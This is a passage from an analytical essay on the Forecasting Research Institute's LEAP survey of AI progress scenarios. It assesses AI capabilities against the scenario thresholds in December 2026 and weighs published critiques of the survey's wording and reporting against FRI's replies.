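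Ride numbers measure adoption, which the scenarios set aside. But Waymo's cars also fall short on capability. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The driving errors matter under FRI's rules, even though the ban itself doesn't, because a Level 5 car would have to cope with such situations.

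Waymo's safety record is strong within those limits. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. In the rapid scenario, cars are 99.9% safer. If that refers to injury crashes, Waymo's rate would have to fall by another factor of 180.

### The scenario thresholds in December 2026

No single scenario describes AI at the end of 2026. The table shows where AI stands in each domain and the next threshold it would have to meet.

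| Domain | Position in December 2026 | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Past slow in mathematics; less clear in laboratory science | Moderate: automated labs with human assistants make quick, incremental advances |
| Software | Past slow, probably short of moderate | Moderate: almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days |
| Writing and music | Unsettled | Moderate: a novel fit to publish after normal editing; a song equal to the best label releases |
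| Driving | Slow | Moderate: Level 5 robo-taxis |
| Robots | Moderate not established | Moderate: household chores in any US home, without help; factory robots that switch tasks easily |

In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard research problems. The Riemann proof alone makes that description look out of date for mathematics. The rapid scenario's examples are cancer cures and new materials for storing energy. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence for these because they also have to work in the physical world.

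The verdict on software depends on progress since May. If the 80% horizon has kept growing 4- to 10-fold a year, it is now between 7 and 12 hours, still far from 40 hours. METR's tasks also leave out much of what a freelancer does, such as working out what a client wants, so AI's actual ability to do freelance software work could be lower.

Writing and music are harder to judge because the thresholds depend on taste. A test would need listeners who don't know which song AI made, or publishers willing to release a novel after ordinary editing. Scores in mathematics and coding are weak evidence of AI's ability in either.

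A polished demonstration of a household robot in one kitchen would satisfy only the slow scenario, because the moderate scenario requires the robot to work in unfamiliar homes.

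## Criticisms of the question and the replies

FRI first reported the scenario forecasts as if experts had given the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording about three weeks later, after two writers on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, pointed out the mistake. They also argued that the question was confusing, and one of them argued that its lowest option, the slow scenario, was too ambitious. FRI's researchers accepted some of these criticisms but defended the question.

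### The "23% chance"

In the summary of the LEAP paper, published on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "the world most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. FRI's announcement on the EA Forum left out "most closely mirroring" and gave a 23% chance of a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer.

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave "the tech leaders' timeline of rapid progress" a 23% chance. But FRI wrote the rapid scenario, and Murphy and colleagues said only that it was the closest of the three to some of AI company leaders' claims.

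Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that FRI had asked about the "best matching" scenario and then dropped those words. The words matter because AI that falls somewhat short of the rapid scenario may still be closer to it than to the moderate one, and would then count as rapid. Similarly, AI that hardly improves after 2025 would count as slow. The figures therefore don't measure how likely AI is to have the abilities each scenario describes.

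Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, agreed in a reply under Bouchard's post that FRI should have included the qualifier, but still thought it fair to present the results as probabilities. Murphy was not speaking officially for FRI.

### Vote shares and probabilities

On 20 November Bouchard also objected that respondents had not given probabilities at all. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't tell you how likely he is to win the election.

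In December, the pseudonymous writer titotal developed the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. FRI had asked what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. It described this in a footnote as the probability that panelists would choose that scenario, but reported the answers in the main text as the probability of rapid progress.

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability p. She expects a share a of the panel to choose rapid if it happens, and a share b to choose it if it doesn't. The vote share she should expect on average, v, is:

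v = p·a + (1 − p)·b

In an example adapted from titotal, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose rapid if it happens, and 20% to choose it if progress is slower. On average, she expects 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose rapid, which is 13 points above her probability of rapid progress.

Whether she should enter 36% depends on the scoring rule. FRI uses squared error, which makes 36% her best answer, with an expected penalty of about 870, compared with about 1,130 for 20%. If FRI scored her on the absolute difference between forecast and result, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks that result is 77% likely. It would still be 20% if she gave rapid progress a 1% chance or a 49% chance.

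The same difficulty affects Bouchard's example, which asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Bouchard thought that anyone who put the chance of an eruption at 51% should answer 100%. That is correct if answers are scored by their distance from the true percentage, but under squared error the best answer is 51%. As titotal argued, there is little reason to expect people to work this out during a long survey.

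Solving the formula for the probability of rapid progress gives p = (v − b) / (a − b), where v is the vote share. The next table applies this to the average answers from Wave 1, treating each group's average as one person's answer.

| Share choosing rapid if it happens (a) | Share choosing rapid if it doesn't (b) | Experts (23% of votes) | Superforecasters (14%) | Public (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
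| 100% | 0% | 23% | 14% | 26% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% | 5% | 20% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% | 20% | 37% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% | No probability fits | 9% |

The experts' 23% could therefore reflect anything from a 4% to a 33% chance of rapid progress, even under these fairly mild assumptions. The vote share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the whole panel will recognize rapid progress when it happens and no one will mistake slower progress for it. Otherwise, the two match only if the errors cancel out.

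A unanimous panel seems unlikely, because panelists may weigh the many abilities in each scenario differently.

It is also unclear how many respondents understood what FRI was asking. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, commented on Bouchard's post that he had mistaken the question for one about which scenario would win the most votes. He took his mistake as evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. According to titotal, others probably made similar mistakes, especially members of the public. FRI had already dropped a question about students' use of AI from its analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation".

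One of titotal's complaints is that the three-and-a-half-page question ends without a reminder of what FRI was asking. This is a little unfair, because the resolution rules come after the scenarios and describe the 2030 vote. But the misworded instruction before the scenarios could easily have misled people.

Mathers still thought the forecasts were evidence against very low probabilities such as Bouchard's, which was well under 1 in 1,000 for AGI by the end of 2032. That seems right. A respondent can expect 23% of the panel to choose rapid while giving rapid progress itself almost no chance, but she must then expect AI to be impressive enough by 2030 for that many experts to choose it. It would be odd to expect that and also think AGI by the end of 2032 is almost impossible.

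### FRI's defence and correction

FRI asked about the panel's votes mainly because it can count them. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, so FRI could not score forecasts of rapid progress directly. Counting votes lets it reward accurate forecasters and find out which groups predicted best.

Murphy cited two papers on this kind of scoring. In 2017 Witkowski and colleagues proposed scoring forecasts against an estimate built from other people's forecasts when the real outcome is unavailable. A 2021 paper led by Ezra Karger, who also co-wrote the LEAP paper, tested a method in which forecasters predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say. These methods support FRI's decision to reward people for predicting a group's judgement. They give less support to calling LEAP's results probabilities, because a forecaster who predicts another group's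 probability answers with a probability, whereas LEAP's respondents predicted a count of votes.

A commenter on titotal's post suggested another advantage, saying that researchers often ask people about others' views because respondents may be more candid when they don't have to state their own.

Karger told titotal that FRI trusts the panel as a whole more than any single expert. He gave the example of a panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. FRI might still learn something about AI from Bob's forecast of his colleagues' votes, even though it would learn nothing from his own vote.

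This is a fair argument for asking about the panel, but the answers are still hard to interpret. As titotal replied, a 50% forecast could come from someone who thinks that rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will judge it correctly, or from someone who thinks the panelists will vote at random.

Karger also disputed that the error had a large effect, saying that the report had five main findings and several pieces of evidence for each. titotal accepted that one badly worded question did not discredit the report, but noted that only a few of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general.

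The criticism most affects the finding that experts expect much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. Murphy and colleagues supported this finding with comparisons on the scenarios, white-collar employment and the Millennium Prize Problems. The scenario question was their most direct evidence, because employment depends on much more than AI's abilities, and they conceded that the implications of company leaders' predictions for the Prize Problems were "somewhat unclear". The finding still holds for the boldest predictions. Elon Musk put the chance that AI will exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 at about 100%, far above the 33% in the table.

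By 2 December FRI had corrected the paper and its EA Forum announcement. Both now give 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the reporting error but doesn't show which question respondents thought they were answering.

To avoid the problem in future, titotal suggested asking people directly how likely each scenario is, even though FRI couldn't score the answers. FRI could then add a question it can score, asking either how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice or what share of the panel would agree if a given scenario came true. Together, the answers would help separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel.

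The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked for probabilities, both in the economic survey by Karger and colleagues and in its Wave 8 question on AGI, but the questions were still about a panel's judgement. Karger and colleagues nevertheless presented their results as the probability that each scenario would most closely describe the real world.

That mistake is probably smaller than the original one. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel's top choice to be wrong one time in ten about whether progress was rapid, should answer 28%.

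### The lack of an option below slow

Bouchard's original complaint was that FRI offered no option below the slow scenario, which Bouchard thought already described AGI or something close to it. In a later comment under titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching that level by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000.

Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to FRI that year and had discussed LEAP with its staff, disagreed. He read the slow scenario as AI doing some of the tasks in various jobs without fully replacing the workers. He thought most of the abilities it described were close to what AI could do in 2025.

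Bouchard's best evidence concerned household robots. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, gave a median date of mid-2032 for a "reliable and general" household robot. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robotics, thought a general-purpose humanoid for household chores would take about another decade. But both forecasts were for a more capable machine than the slow scenario's robot, which still needs occasional help, so later dates are to be expected.

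Bouchard also cited experts surveyed in 2020 and 2021, who expected 47% of the time spent washing dishes to be automatable within ten years. That suggests there was real disagreement about the robot, though Bouchard found the figure hard to interpret. Progress in mathematics and software has since passed the slow scenario's thresholds, so Bouchard's estimate now looks much too low for the scenario as a whole.

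The lack of an option for less progress than the slow scenario is still a problem. Someone who expected AI to stop improving in 2025 had to choose slow, and so did someone who expected everything in the slow scenario to come true. Murphy and Tereick replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario. That makes the question answerable, but FRI can't distinguish these two views in the results.

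Murphy and colleagues added to the confusion by describing slow progress in the paper's summary as a "plateau at close-to-current levels", with few improvements in capabilities. But the scenario's software threshold was well beyond GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025, so quite a lot of progress would also count as slow. The 28% of votes that experts expected for slow is therefore not a forecast of how many panelists will say that AI has stalled.

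Murphy defended the short list of scenarios by arguing that extra options would make the survey longer and that tired respondents give worse answers. FRI had tried versions with a section on current capabilities, but these also added to the burden on respondents. Tereick agreed that, in hindsight, FRI could have added an option for progress that fell short of all three scenarios. This option would have taken one line, so survey length is a weak reason for leaving it out.

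Murphy also mentioned that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Another commenter, Toby Crisford, found this hard to believe and suggested defining the slow scenario as no significant improvement since 2025, with a separate question about what AI can do now. If experts could not agree on whether AI had reached the slow scenario in 2025, they may well disagree about which scenario fits in 2030, and the vote share will then be a poor guide to the probability.

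### Whether the scenarios influenced the answers

Bouchard suspected that the choice of scenarios had also caused anchoring. Because even the slowest scenario was so ambitious, respondents might have seen a lot of progress as the minimum and raised their forecasts.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In a 2023 FRI survey that Bouchard cited, the median respondent put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When FRI asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as the risk of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. Murphy replied that the gap arose because very small probabilities are especially hard to measure. The scenario question does not involve such small probabilities, so an effect near that size is unlikely.

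Bouchard's other example came from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. Murphy thought people could reasonably see these as different achievements. The two questions also had different instructions and followed different material, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap.

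In a cleaner comparison from the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked two groups when machines would outperform humans at every task, but worded the question differently. One group gave the probability of this happening by certain years, and the other gave the years by which the probability would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years, while the second group's implied 17 years. This is better evidence that a question's format can substantially change experts' forecasts, though it does not show that FRI's three scenarios did so.

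Tereick doubted that the wording had much effect. If most respondents had considered the slow scenario almost out of reach, they should have expected nearly everyone to vote for it, since anything less also counts as slow. Instead, experts expected it to get 28% of the vote. Bouchard objected that answers to a single version of a question can't rule out a wording effect, because the wording may have shaped those answers.

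Tereick's stronger argument was that other LEAP questions left room for very low forecasts. One used the Technological Richter Scale, whose lowest level covered inventions comparable to a leading brand of windscreen wiper. According to Murphy and colleagues, experts gave only a 16% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be no greater than that of the video recorder. They seem to have expected substantial progress even when FRI offered them less ambitious options. This makes a very large anchoring effect unlikely, but the scenarios could still have moved the answers by several points.

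FRI could measure the effect with a split-sample test, randomly showing half of the respondents the original three scenarios and the other half the same three plus "no significant improvement since 2025". If the choice of scenarios has no effect, the new option should take votes only from slow, and the two together should get about 28% from experts. A combined figure of 40% would show that the original list had pushed forecasts upwards. With roughly 150 experts in each half and answers as varied as in Wave 1, FRI could probably detect a difference of four or five percentage points.

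FRI could run a similar test to compare vote shares with probabilities, asking half the respondents what share of the panel will choose rapid and the other half how likely rapid progress is. A clear difference would show how far the 23% is from experts' beliefs. Similar answers would be harder to interpret, because respondents might expect a united panel or might have misread the question about votes. To tell which explanation is right, FRI would also need to ask what share of the panel would choose rapid if rapid progress happened, and what share would choose it if it didn't.

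The February 2026 repeat can't isolate the effect of the wording, because FRI gave the new wording to everyone and months had passed since Wave 1. Murphy said in the exchange with Bouchard that LEAP was already testing framing and that FRI would share more about the tests.
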